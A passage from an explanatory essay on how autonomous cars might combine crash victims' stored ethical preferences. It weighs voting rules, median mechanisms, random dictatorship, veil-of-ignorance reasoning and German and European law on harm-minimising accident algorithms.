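Even modest rates of exaggeration could often change what the car does in a group of three. Suppose all three people in the running example believe in equal weights, and each independently has a 25% chance of exaggerating to protect themselves, about the rate in the Milan experiment before any feedback. The car would then swerve about 34% of the time, even though all three think it should go straight. At the overall rate of 44%, it would swerve about 47% of the time. In a national electorate with equal numbers of committed riders and walkers, the same exaggerations would mostly cancel out and leave the mean close to 0.5. With three people, one pedestrian's exaggeration is enough to change the manoeuvre unless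 the occupant also exaggerates.

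## Rules that discourage misreporting, and what they cost

When a car uses the mean of three people's records, one pedestrian can make it swerve by storing 0 instead of 0.5, even if everyone involved thinks it should go straight. A different aggregation rule might remove her reason to misreport, and it would also be fairer to people who never think about strategy. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that when a rule rewards misreporting, poorly informed people cast less effective votes and everyone else wastes effort working out how to vote. In a crash, someone who had never read about the safest answer could be at more risk than someone who had.

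### Why two manoeuvres are easier than three

The main obstacle is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. It covers any rule that meets three conditions:

- It always chooses exactly one option, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- People may rank the options in any order.

Under such a rule, either one fixed person always gets their first choice, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting.

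The earlier crash with an occupant, a pedestrian and a cyclist shows how. Each had a different first choice among going straight, swerving left and swerving right. Suppose the car counts first choices and breaks ties by going straight. If all three report truthfully, the vote is tied and the car goes straight, which endangers the pedestrian. If the pedestrian records her second choice, swerving right, as her first, the car swerves right by two votes to one and endangers the cyclist instead. Another rule might prevent this misreport, but by the theorem it would allow a different one unless it made somebody a dictator.

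The pedestrian would have to guess which preferences the others had stored, which might discourage her from misreporting her own. Computer scientists have also looked for rules under which a useful lie is too hard to compute. Conitzer and Walsh list several, including the single transferable vote, but the difficulty depends on having many options. Three manoeuvres have only six possible rankings, so anybody could try them all.

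The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two manoeuvres, because only two options can win. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, notes that people then have no reason to vote dishonestly. A vote for swerving can only make swerving more likely, so somebody who wants the car to go straight can't gain by voting to swerve.

A designer could therefore limit every car to two manoeuvres, such as braking in lane and whichever swerve has the fewest expected deaths. The software would have to choose the pair without looking at anyone's record, or people could misreport to influence the choice. But the limit might rule out a third manoeuvre that everybody in the crash would have preferred.

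### The median of the stored weights

The theorem also doesn't apply if people's preferences are single-peaked. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) defines a preference as single-peaked if the options lie along a line, the person has one favourite, and moving further from it in either direction is always worse. Preferences about the occupant weight could easily be single-peaked, since somebody who wants 0.4 would presumably rather have 0.5 than 0.6.

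With an odd number of such people, the median is strategyproof, a result that Weymark traces to Duncan Black in 1948. Suppose three people want weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the median is 0.5. The person who wants 0.9 gains nothing by storing 1, because the median is still 0.5. If she stores a number below 0.5, the median falls, which is worse for her. Similarly, the person who wants 0.2 can raise the median but not lower it, and the third person already has what he wants. If the rule used the mean instead, the person who wants 0.9 could raise the result from 0.53 to 0.57 by storing 1.

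With an even number of people, taking the midpoint of the two middle records makes misreporting useful again. If an occupant wants 0.8 and a pedestrian wants 0.4, the midpoint is 0.6, but the pedestrian can store 0 and get exactly 0.4. One remedy is to add a fixed ballot that belongs to nobody. If that ballot is 0.5, the median of the three numbers is 0.5 whether the pedestrian stores 0.4 or 0.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that use only each person's favourite, treat everybody alike and never choose a result when everybody would prefer another. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of people's ballots and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than people.

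But some people's preferences can't be expressed as a single point on the line. Someone who would accept a modest danger for strangers but not a grave one, like some people in De Melo, Marsella and Gratch's experiments, might want 0.3 when the risks are small and 0.7 when they are grave. Conitzer and Walsh observe that declaring such votes invalid just forces people to misreport. A form with room for only one number also forces them to misreport.

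### Honest answers can still be selfish

Under a strategyproof rule, people gain nothing by misreporting what they want, but they may want their own safety instead of what they judge to be right.

Suppose everyone in the crash with one occupant and two pedestrians wants only to survive. The occupant stores 1 and each pedestrian stores 0. All three reports are honest, and their median is 0. If the odds change so that swerving gives the occupant a 0.99 chance of dying and going straight gives each pedestrian a 0.01 chance, the car still uses w = 0, and the occupant's death has no weight. The weighted loss is 0 for swerving and 0.02 for going straight, so the car swerves, accepting 0.99 expected deaths to avoid 0.02.

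A majority vote gives the same result, since both pedestrians vote for swerving. The mean of the records is 1/3, which makes the loss 0.33 for swerving and 0.013 for going straight, so the car would go straight. The mean does far better in this crash than the other two rules, even though it is the only one of the three that people can manipulate.

The median is better when only some people are selfish. Suppose again that, with the original odds, all three people believe in equal weights but each has a 25% chance of exaggerating to protect themselves. Under the median, the car swerves only if both pedestrians exaggerate, which happens about 6% of the time, compared with 34% under the mean. If each person's chance of exaggerating is 44%, the figures are 19% and 47%.

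Moulin's fixed ballots offer more protection. With three people, the designer can add at most two of them. The table shows the result when the people store 1, 0 and 0.

| Fixed ballots | Median of all five | Original odds (0.9 against 0.3 each) | Extreme odds (0.99 against 0.01 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (same as no fixed ballots) | 0 | Swerve | Swerve |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.33 | Swerve | Straight |
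| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Straight | Straight |

The ballots at 1/3 and 2/3 produce the same result as the mean would if everyone exaggerated as much as suited them, without anyone having to exaggerate. Conitzer and Walsh describe the general idea, called the revelation principle. If a rule leads to a good result when people act strategically, some other rule leads to the same result when they report honestly.

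With two ballots at 0.5, the result differs from 0.5 only if all three people are above it or all three are below it. The same approach works for the bus with 40 passengers and a cyclist ahead, where 40 fixed ballots at 0.5 would keep the result at 0.5 even if every passenger stored 1. But if occupants always store 1 and people outside always store 0, the regulator's ballots determine the result of every crash that involves both groups. The scheme then amounts to a mandatory setting, which could be imposed without collecting anyone's records.

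The median's guarantee also assumes that a person wants the same weight in every crash, which may not be true of somebody who stores one number for both riding and walking. Suppose a person is the occupant in a third of these crashes and would be safest overall with a combined weight of 0.5. Everybody else either always rides and stores 1, or always walks and stores 0. When she is the occupant, both pedestrians have stored 0, so the median is 0 whatever she stores. When she is on foot, the other two records are 1 and 0, so hers is the median. Her record matters only when she is walking, so she is safest if she stores 0 rather than 0.5.

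### Medians of preference vectors

For preference vectors, the simplest extension is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately. It is strategyproof for people who want the combined vector to be as close as possible to their own. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, explain that with two weights and an odd number of people, it is the only kind of rule that is strategyproof, treats everybody alike, and never chooses a result when everybody would prefer another.

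The rule can produce a result whose total distance from people's vectors is larger than the smallest possible total. With two weights, it is up to 12% larger for three people, and this worst case approaches 41% for large groups. With more weights, the known upper limit on the ratio of the two totals is the square root of the number of weights, or about 4.8 for a vector of 23 weights.

People who act together can still manipulate the coordinate-wise median. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* credits the proof to Sui and Boutilier's *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*. Suppose again that an occupant, a pedestrian and a cyclist each care only about deaths in their own group, giving those a weight of 1 and deaths in the other groups a weight of 0. The median of every weight is then 0, and none of them can improve on this by acting alone.

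But the occupant and the pedestrian could both store 1/2 for occupants, 1/2 for pedestrians and 0 for cyclists. The medians would then be 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which is closer to what those two want (a distance of 0.71 instead of 1) and further from what the cyclist wants (1.22 instead of 1). Strangers can't arrange this on the road, but a motoring association and a walkers' group could advise their members to do it. Joint misreporting can also be benign. If all three people stored 1/3 for each group, the result would be closer to what each of them wants, at a distance of 0.82.

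More fundamentally, people in a crash care about which manoeuvre the car makes, not about distances between vectors. Suppose going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9 and swerving would kill a cyclist with probability 0.6. Three people have stored these weights.

| Person | Pedestrian's death | Cyclist's death | Preferred manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.5 | 0.2 | Swerve |
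| Second person | 0.1 | 0.9 | Straight |
| Third person | 0.9 | 0.9 | Swerve |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.9 | Straight |

With the median weights, the loss is 0.45 for going straight and 0.54 for swerving, so the car goes straight. If Nadia raises her reported weight on a pedestrian's death to 0.9, the median rises to 0.9. The loss from going straight becomes 0.81, and the car swerves as she wants. A direct majority vote would have made it swerve without anyone misreporting. When there are only two manoeuvres, voting on them is therefore safer against misreporting than combining the weights.

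The coordinate-wise median also gives minorities less influence than averaging does. If more than half of the voters have identical preferences, the median of every weight is the majority's weight. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* notes that the minority then loses every dispute even when everyone is truthful, whereas under averaging the majority has to misreport to win every dispute.

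The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a tug of war in which each voter pulls the result towards their own vector with the same force. A voter can gain by reporting a vector in a different direction, which changes the angle of the pull, but not by reporting a more extreme one in the same direction, because the force stays the same. In the paper's three-voter example, an honest voter can end up about 15% further from what she wants than if she had told the best lie.

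El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no general limit to this ratio, although a voter can gain a lot only if their wishes are in a very particular place. With enough voters, the gain is limited by a factor that depends on how opinions are spread, which is reassuring for a national electorate but not for three people in a crash. They also warn of a vicious circle in which strategic voters concentrate on the issue that already divides people most. If that issue were whether to favor passengers or pedestrians, people's views about protecting children could end up having almost no effect.

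### Letting one person's record decide by lot

Random dictatorship avoids most of these problems by not combining preferences. Zeckhauser describes it as putting every ballot in a revolving drum, drawing one and carrying out the choice on it. A car would pick one of the people in the crash at random and follow that person's recorded preferences.

People do best by reporting their preferences honestly under this rule, because each person's record either decides the outcome or has no effect. Suppose there are three people and Nadia's favourite manoeuvre is swerving left. If she names swerving right instead, she moves a one-third chance from her favourite to something she likes less. The chances of all the other manoeuvres stay the same, so she can't gain indirectly by making a worse one less likely.

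The rule also gives minorities a proportional share. A 40% minority gets its way in 40% of disputes on average, and this share doesn't shrink as the groups' preferences move further apart, as it does under averaging. The car would also have to retrieve only one record, though it would still need to know how many people were at risk to make a fair draw.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, nevertheless listed this scheme among his "unattractive examples" of strategyproof rules. Another example draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. If everyone in a crash preferred the same one of three manoeuvres, this second scheme would leave it out of the vote a third of the time.

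Gibbard had hoped for a better scheme but proved that none exists. When people may rank the options in any order, every strategyproof scheme that uses chance is a lottery over rules where either only one person's vote counts or only two options can win. If there are at least three options and the scheme must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, it must choose one person by lottery and follow only that person's vote. He called such lotteries a "grossly defective" way for a community to make decisions.

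Zeckhauser objects that the draw ignores compromises. In his example, two voters have opposite first choices, but both like a third option almost as much. In a crash, one manoeuvre might be certain to kill the pedestrian, another certain to kill the occupant, and a third might give each of them a 10% chance of dying. Each person's first choice is the manoeuvre that is harmless to them, so random dictatorship gives each a 50% chance of dying, although both would prefer the 10% chance.

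He then showed that no voting system based on self-interested ballots can always avoid this kind of waste unless it sometimes gives some people their best outcome and everyone else their worst. He thought that was especially hard to accept in major decisions, which should reflect more than one person's preferences.

The lottery also doesn't make people less selfish. In the crash with odds of 0.99 and 0.01, self-interested pedestrians would win the draw two times in three, and the occupant would have a 66% chance of dying. Random dictatorship is easier to defend when one occupant and one pedestrian face equal risks, because a majority vote would be tied and the draw amounts to a coin toss.

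### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Another approach is to ask people what they would want if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be. For someone equally likely to be anyone involved, the risk of dying is the expected number of deaths divided by the number of people. A purely selfish person in that position will therefore prefer the manoeuvre with the fewest expected deaths. In the original example with three people, that manoeuvre is going straight.

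Harsanyi built a theory of morality on this idea, in addition to his theorem about adding up preferences. He argued that a moral judgement is the preference somebody would have if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's position. If that person follows expected utility theory, they will choose whatever gives the highest average utility. When only survival matters and every death is equally bad, they will choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. But a person who might turn out to be 8 or 80 could think that dying at 8 was worse, so Harsanyi's argument could also favour the young.

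John Rawls made a similar thought experiment famous as the "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that this ignorance rules out prejudiced or self-interested reasoning. But Rawls denied that people behind the veil should assume they have an equal chance of occupying each position. He argued that, with so much at stake and no basis for any probabilities, they would make the worst position as good as possible. He meant this for a society's basic institutions. Applied to crashes, it would require a car to minimise the highest risk that any one person faces.

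The two approaches agree in the original crash but can come apart when there are more pedestrians.

| Crash | Risk in a random position: straight / swerve | Highest individual risk: straight / swerve | Harsanyi | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One occupant (0.9), two pedestrians (0.3 each) | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.3 / 0.9 | Straight | Straight |
| One occupant (0.9), five pedestrians (0.3 each) | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.3 / 0.9 | Swerve | Straight |
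| One occupant (0.99), two pedestrians (0.01 each) | 0.007 / 0.33 | 0.01 / 0.99 | Straight | Straight |

Both are better than the median in the last row. In the second row, Rawls's principle protects the occupant but raises expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.5. Harsanyi's approach seems more suitable there because the car has estimates of the risks and the number of people is known, which gives the chooser some basis for probabilities. A follower of Rawls could reply that nobody should have to bear a 90% risk so that others can avoid a 30% one.

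Doctors face the same disagreement when they have too few intensive-care beds. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that people often take the veil of ignorance to favour whoever is worst off, whereas Peter Singer and colleagues suppose that a rational egoist would assume equal chances. In the paper's survey, an overwhelming majority of members of the public chose to send a lifeboat to five people rather than to one. The survey didn't ask them to imagine a veil, so many people may reach Harsanyi's answer in simple cases without his argument.

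A rule that someone would have chosen behind the veil of ignorance may still kill them. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that whether something is in a person's interest depends on the risks at the time of the decision, not on what happens later. If flying is much safer than going by boat, a friend's advice to fly is good even if the plane then crashes. This is a fair reply to a victim who could have been in any position when society adopted the rule, but a weaker one to someone who has never ridden in a driverless car and never expected to.

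### Experiments with an imaginary veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested the effect of this kind of reasoning in seven experiments with 6,261 participants, reported in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. Some participants first considered what they would want in a dilemma if they didn't know which of those affected they would be, then answered the ordinary version of the same dilemma. They were more likely to choose the option that did the most good overall than people who had not done the exercise. This happened in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one, a real choice between charities, and a question about policy for self-driving cars.

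A 2021 follow-up by Huang and colleagues is closer to the problem of riders and walkers, because the participants already knew which side they were on. It asked younger and older people whether hospitals short of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic should give priority to the young. Older participants tended to oppose this, but they tended to support it if they had first considered the question while imagining they didn't know their own age. A second, larger study by the same team replicated the result.

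These results favour Harsanyi, but *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* points towards Rawls. Its participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off member first, and more likely to stick with their choice after learning how it affected them. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues told people their chances and asked about saving more lives, while participants in the AI study chose who should get help in an unequal group. Either way, the wording of a veil question could affect the occupant weight that people store.

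The AI paper also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Iason Gabriel to use the veil to choose general principles instead of judging one case at a time. The public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. A form could ask road users to choose between "fewest expected deaths" and "lowest risk for the person most at risk", so no one would have to infer 23 weights from their answers to a series of gruesome dilemmas.

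*Moral Decision Making* applies veil-of-ignorance reasoning to the gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy. Anyone designing a veil question for the form would have to avoid hinting at a role in the crash. The results of *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* suggest that even a picture drawn from the passenger's seat could influence the preferences people store.

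### Whether real people can stay ignorant

People in an experiment can imagine not knowing who they are because their answers don't affect their own safety, but a stored preference does affect it. A retired man who never takes taxis can do the exercise carefully, conclude that all lives count equally, and still store 0 because he knows he will be on foot. The exercise may change his moral judgement or make him more reluctant to ignore it, but it doesn't remove his incentive to misreport.

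Partial uncertainty about one's role can be enough, though. With the original odds, a selfish person wants the car to go straight if she is the occupant in more than a quarter of her crashes. With odds of 0.99 and 0.01, the threshold falls to one crash in a hundred, which even a keen walker who occasionally takes a taxi might exceed. So a little uncertainty helps most in the crashes where a selfish majority would do the most harm. It doesn't change the preferences of people who are certain they will never ride.

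Requiring people to record a single number at 16 could preserve some of this uncertainty, because many would not know whether they would later commute by taxi or on foot. But a teenager in a remote village, or one who could never afford a taxi, might already have a good idea. The record would also soon be out of date, since nobody could revise it. A milder rule would let people change their records at any time, with each change taking effect a year later. This would stop an app from raising Nadia's weight whenever she got into a taxi, but it would make no difference to somebody who always walks.

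The surest way to remove the incentive to misreport is to use each record only in crashes that don't involve the person who stored it. The retired man would gain no protection by storing 0, because only other people's records would be used in his crash. He might still store 0 out of sympathy for other pedestrians. This rule would also mean that the car's decision no longer took into account the preferences of the people it put at risk.

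## Whether the preferences of those involved should decide at all

The third and last premise of the argument for consulting the people in a crash was that combining their preferences treats everyone fairly. Four objections to that premise would remain even if everyone stored a sincere preference and the car found every record in time.

### A person's claim not to be killed

A person's claim not to be killed doesn't seem to depend on how other people vote. If two pedestrians outvote an occupant, it is hard to see how their votes could make it permissible for the car to kill him.

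The philosopher John Harris makes a similar complaint about the Moral Machine. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, discuss one of his examples, an English case from 1884. Two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy, who was in a coma, to save themselves and a third man. They were charged with murder even though they had killed one person to save three.

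Paulo and colleagues reply that the sailors acted in an emergency, while a regulator can write a general rule in advance. If the regulator refused to choose between two people whom a car endangers, both could die when the car could have saved one. They think this is a serious harm to accept in order to keep the law "blameless".

A defender of stored preferences can add that everyone at risk has the same claim. The occupant can't argue that his claim rules out swerving, because the pedestrians could make the same argument against going straight. Equal claims don't determine which way the car should go, so some procedure has to, and a vote among the people at risk might be as fair as any other.

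This reply is weaker when somebody was safe until the car turned towards her. Suppose a car is heading for two pedestrians and could swerve onto the pavement, where a cyclist is locking up her bicycle. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) describe Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that it is wrong to create a new threat to someone but acceptable to redirect an existing threat to spare lives. On that view, the car may swerve. Germany's ethics commission was stricter. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, its rules forbid a car to change course and sacrifice people who were not involved, which would rule out hitting the cyclist. Neither view depends on how many people want the car to swerve.

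Stored preferences could easily conflict with the commission's rule. Bergmann and colleagues put 189 people in a virtual-reality car and gave them four seconds to choose between two lanes, each blocked by an obstacle, usually a person. Participants were willing to drive onto the pavement if it saved more lives. They were young (24 on average) and nobody was in real danger, but their choices suggest that a majority might well vote to endanger the cyclist.

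### Prejudice in the records

Some preferences are unjust even when people hold them sincerely. The Moral Machine did not test preferences about race or religion, but the CREP paper cites smaller studies in which many people favoured compatriots over foreigners and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. A car that accurately combined such preferences would discriminate too.

The natural reply is to leave features such as age off the form. Most people may want that, at least if the form lets them say so. Paulo and colleagues report Bigman and Gray's figures on age. When participants had to choose, 96.1% preferred to save children over elderly people. In a later study, which allowed equal treatment and worded the options more evenly, 61.1% chose equal treatment and 38.8% favoured the young.

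However, the three people in a crash may not share the view of most of the population. If they were drawn at random from that second group of participants, a car that followed the majority of the three would favour the young about 33% of the time.

An option to treat people equally would also need a clear definition, because it could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random. As Paulo and colleagues point out, a random choice between a larger and a smaller group would kill the larger group about half the time, and hardly anyone in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted to save fewer people.

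Leaving features off the form doesn't prevent indirect discrimination. If people who walk in a city are mostly poorer than people who take taxis, a high occupant weight shifts risk to the poor even if income isn't on the form. A mandatory setting could have the same effect, but a regulator could measure it and correct the setting.

### Like crashes with different endings

Most people expect the law to treat like cases alike. Suppose the earlier crash with one occupant and two pedestrians happens on a Monday. The occupant has stored 0.7 and each pedestrian 0.2, so the car swerves as before. On Tuesday the same thing happens at the same corner, but a different person has booked the taxi and has stored 0.9. That change alone raises the mean to 0.43, so the car goes straight and each pedestrian faces a 30% chance of dying.

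A defender can reply that the two crashes differ because the people in them want different things. Doctors can fairly treat two patients with the same illness differently if one of them refuses an operation. But that patient is deciding about her own body, so the comparison supports letting an occupant's recorded preferences change the occupant's own risk, not the risk to pedestrians who never agreed to it.

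Juries are a closer comparison, since two juries may reach different verdicts on similar evidence. People tolerate this partly because jurors have heard the evidence and have no stake in the verdict. The people in a crash recorded their preferences before they could know anything about it, and their own lives may depend on the decision.

### Whether popularity makes a rule right

Harris also objects that "majorities are not necessarily right". He compares the Moral Machine to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer.

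Paulo and colleagues accept that majorities can be wrong, but argue that individual experts can be too. They cite research suggesting that the order and wording of questions influence professional philosophers' moral judgements much as they do everyone else's. The CREP paper warns that ignoring the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with the "tyranny of the unusual few". It also argues for listening to the public because wide agreement across cultures can support a moral judgement if nobody has traced it to bias, and because the public should help shape policy in a democracy.

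These are good reasons to consult a whole society, but not to consult just three strangers in a crash. Three people are not a cross-section of the public, and their agreement is almost no evidence of what other cultures think.

Voting is easier to defend as a fair way to share an unavoidable danger than as a way to find the right answer. But if fairness is the aim, it is unclear why a vote is better than a lottery, which would give the smaller side some chance of getting the outcome it prefers.

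### Limiting what people may store

One fix is to put fundamental rights ahead of preferences. The car would first rule out any manoeuvre that violates somebody's rights, such as swerving onto an occupied pavement. From the rest, it would choose the one with the fewest expected deaths, using people's recorded preferences only to break ties.

Two risk estimates would almost never tie exactly, so a regulator would have to define a near-tie, for example by limiting the range of the combined occupant weight. The table applies to a choice between a manoeuvre that endangers only occupants and one that endangers only people outside the car.

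| Permitted occupant weight | Expected deaths outside, per expected death inside, at which records can matter |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Any number |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.82 to 1.22 |

With a limit of 0.6, the car would never accept more than 1.5 expected deaths outside to avoid one inside, however much everyone exaggerated. In Monday's and Tuesday's crashes, the expected deaths are 0.6 outside and 0.9 inside, a ratio of 0.67. Under the narrowest range in the table, the car would go straight on both days.

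Treating close cases as ties makes sense because the estimates are so uncertain, but preferences may not break the ties. If one occupant and one pedestrian face equal risks, and each stores the most self-protective weight allowed, the mean is 0.5. That favors neither of them, so the car might as well choose at random.

A more radical restriction would let people store only a waiver that reduces the weight of their own death. Suppose every life counts equally, except that the occupant has asked the car to count his death as half. The loss from swerving falls from 0.9 to 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 from going straight, so the car swerves. Swerving raises expected deaths from 0.6 to 0.9, but the extra danger falls on the person who accepted it.

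Waivers avoid many of the problems with voting. Other people can't override the occupant's claim, the form has no questions about anyone's age or sex, and two crashes end differently only because someone chose a different risk for himself. A selfish person gains nothing by misreporting, because the only preference he can record makes him less safe.

Waivers have their own dangers. A depressed person might sign one during a bad month, and an employer or relative might pressure someone into signing. A taxi company could offer cheaper fares to passengers who signed one, and poor passengers would be most likely to accept. The law would have to ban such offers, and it might require people to confirm their waivers periodically.

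### Filtering public judgements through ethical theory

The ethicists Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane propose a different solution, "collective reflective equilibrium in practice" (CREP). It adapts John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. CREP starts with the public's judgements and aims for a justified policy rather than agreement on one moral theory.

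Researchers first screen the public's answers. They discard results that depend on people's mood or the wording of a question, and check that the sample represents the population. They also compare what people say with what they do, which can be very different. In surveys the paper cites, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Crash preferences are hard to check this way because almost nobody will ever face the choice.

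Policymakers and other deliberators then compare the remaining judgements with several ethical theories. The table summarises what *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* concludes about four preferences. Contractualism here means choosing a rule from behind the veil of ignorance.

| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
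|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Yes | Yes | No, on a strict view | Should shape policy |
| Save women before men | No | No | No | Rejected |
| Save the young before the old | Yes | Plausibly, if the age gap is large | No | Needs more deliberation |
| Save non-disabled people first | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disability | No | Inconclusive |

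The filter deals well with clear prejudice, because a preference that every reasonable theory rejects has no influence, however popular it is. It is less helpful when the theories disagree. The paper states that it has no ready method for handling a widespread judgement that some theories support and others reject, so the result could depend on which theories the deliberators include and how much weight they give each one.

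CREP would also produce one policy for everybody, so individual records would have little use. In a preference scheme, it might be most useful for deciding which questions belong on the form. Neither utilitarianism nor contractualism gives passengers extra weight merely for being passengers, but a contractualist may consider who is responsible for a risk and could argue that people who chose to ride should bear more of it. A form filtered this way might therefore allow occupant weights somewhat below 0.5 but not above it.

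### What German law forbids

Germany has the most explicit rules, set out by a transport ministry (BMVI) commission in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). They prohibit distinguishing between people in an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. According to a summary by the Australian research centre iMOVE, the rules also require that protecting human life always have top priority and that drivers be able to decide whether anyone else receives their vehicle's data. A compulsory scheme that broadcast people's preferences would be hard to reconcile with the rule on data.

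The commission's rules were only recommendations, but parliament made the ban on personal features law in 2021. The current text is in the road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026. It requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
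- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it considers how important each is and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal features.

The third condition clearly forbids a preference vector with entries for age, sex or social status, even if everyone in the crash agrees on the weights. The occupant weight is a harder case, because sitting in a car describes where someone is, which is not obviously a personal feature. But a low or high weight could make the car choose the manoeuvre with more expected deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the system aim to reduce harm. Paulo and colleagues describe German regulation of these dilemmas as still ambiguous.

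The act would also affect privacy. After an accident or an unplanned swerve, the car's keeper must store information the car received from outside, presumably including a pedestrian's preference if her phone had sent it. People who need this data to pursue or defend a legal claim over the accident can ask the keeper for it, so deleting the records to protect privacy might not be an option.

### European and British positions

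The ban on weighing personal features also applies to cars with European approval, because they must meet the technical conditions of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* to drive themselves in Germany. In 2021, European law still assumed that every vehicle had a driver, according to a bill before the German Bundestag. The European Union has since created a type approval for driverless vehicles. The current German act accepts it as an alternative to a national permit, which was still the only route in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text of the act from November 2023.

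Permission to operate self-driving cars still depends on national authorities. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls for a harmonised EU-wide permit as a strategic goal.

An independent expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). According to *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023), the group recommended that driverless vehicles should cause less harm than conventional driving. A preference scheme could meet that standard overall and still choose the more harmful manoeuvre in a particular crash.

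Britain's position is less settled because the government's safety principles are still in draft. The table shows how the German act and the British clauses on minimising harm and disproportionate risk, read plainly, would apply to different versions of the scheme.

| Version of the scheme | German act | British draft principles |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector with age, sex or status | Forbidden | Likely conflict, since some groups would face more risk |
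| Any occupant weight from 0 to 1 | Doubtful, because the car may increase harm | Conflict if one group kept coming off worse |
| Records that settle only near-ties | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Waivers of one's own protection | Unclear, because the weight depends on who the person is | Unclear, because expected harm may rise |

### One setting for everyone, or limited choice

A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by choosing one setting for every car. Similar crashes would then have similar outcomes, and the car wouldn't have to identify anybody. Paulo and colleagues note that new laws in a constitutional democracy must respect fundamental rights, which gives minorities some protection from a hostile majority. A minority could still lose every vote on an issue that rights don't cover, such as exactly how much weight to give the safety of a car's occupants.

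A setting that officials or experts choose may also conflict with public opinion. Participants in a study by Bergmann and colleagues took potential victims' ages into account, which the German commission had ruled out. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, thought it unfortunate that citizens couldn't voice their preferences to the commission, especially where its specialists disagreed, though he didn't think a poll should decide the matter. The disagreement over age doesn't prove the commission wrong, since many people choose equal treatment when a survey allows it.

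Public attitudes could also change as driverless cars become normal. Paulo and colleagues suggest that rules which seem acceptable while most cars have human drivers may no longer seem so ten years later. A legislature can revise a single setting for all cars, although this may take longer than it would take individuals to update their recorded preferences.

In one survey that Lin cites, 44% of respondents preferred a personal ethics setting, while 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide. *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) defends settings that users can change. The responsibility gap is the worry that nobody is properly responsible for what an autonomous machine does. Bracanović, by contrast, builds on the German commission's reasoning to argue against ethics settings of any kind.

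Formosa argues for a compromise, a mandated default with limited user control, and draws on research into choice architecture, the study of how the way options are presented influences what people choose. Many people keep whatever default they get, so the default would probably apply in far more crashes than settings users chose themselves. If the law also kept the occupant weight between 0.4 and 0.6, even the most selfish user could do only limited harm.

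His compromise is simpler than combining everybody's preferences, because the car needs only its own user's choice. It gives the user some freedom and lets the legislature protect everyone else. Pedestrians would have no say in a particular crash, but they could vote for the legislators who set the default and the limits.

Reed and colleagues, who are more sceptical of user choice, object that Contissa and colleagues' knob gives users a heavy responsibility, since a selfish setting could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. Developers would also have to decide how a car behaves in each mode. Offering only a narrow range of settings reduces the users' responsibility, but developers would still have to make those decisions.

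### Public deliberation and the Reed Mobility project

Reed and colleagues prefer to ask communities what they expect before driverless vehicles arrive. The consultancy Reed Mobility led their project, which aimed to develop an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of the values that should guide a vehicle's behaviour. To keep the task manageable, they asked only about a self-driving shuttle bus in a city.

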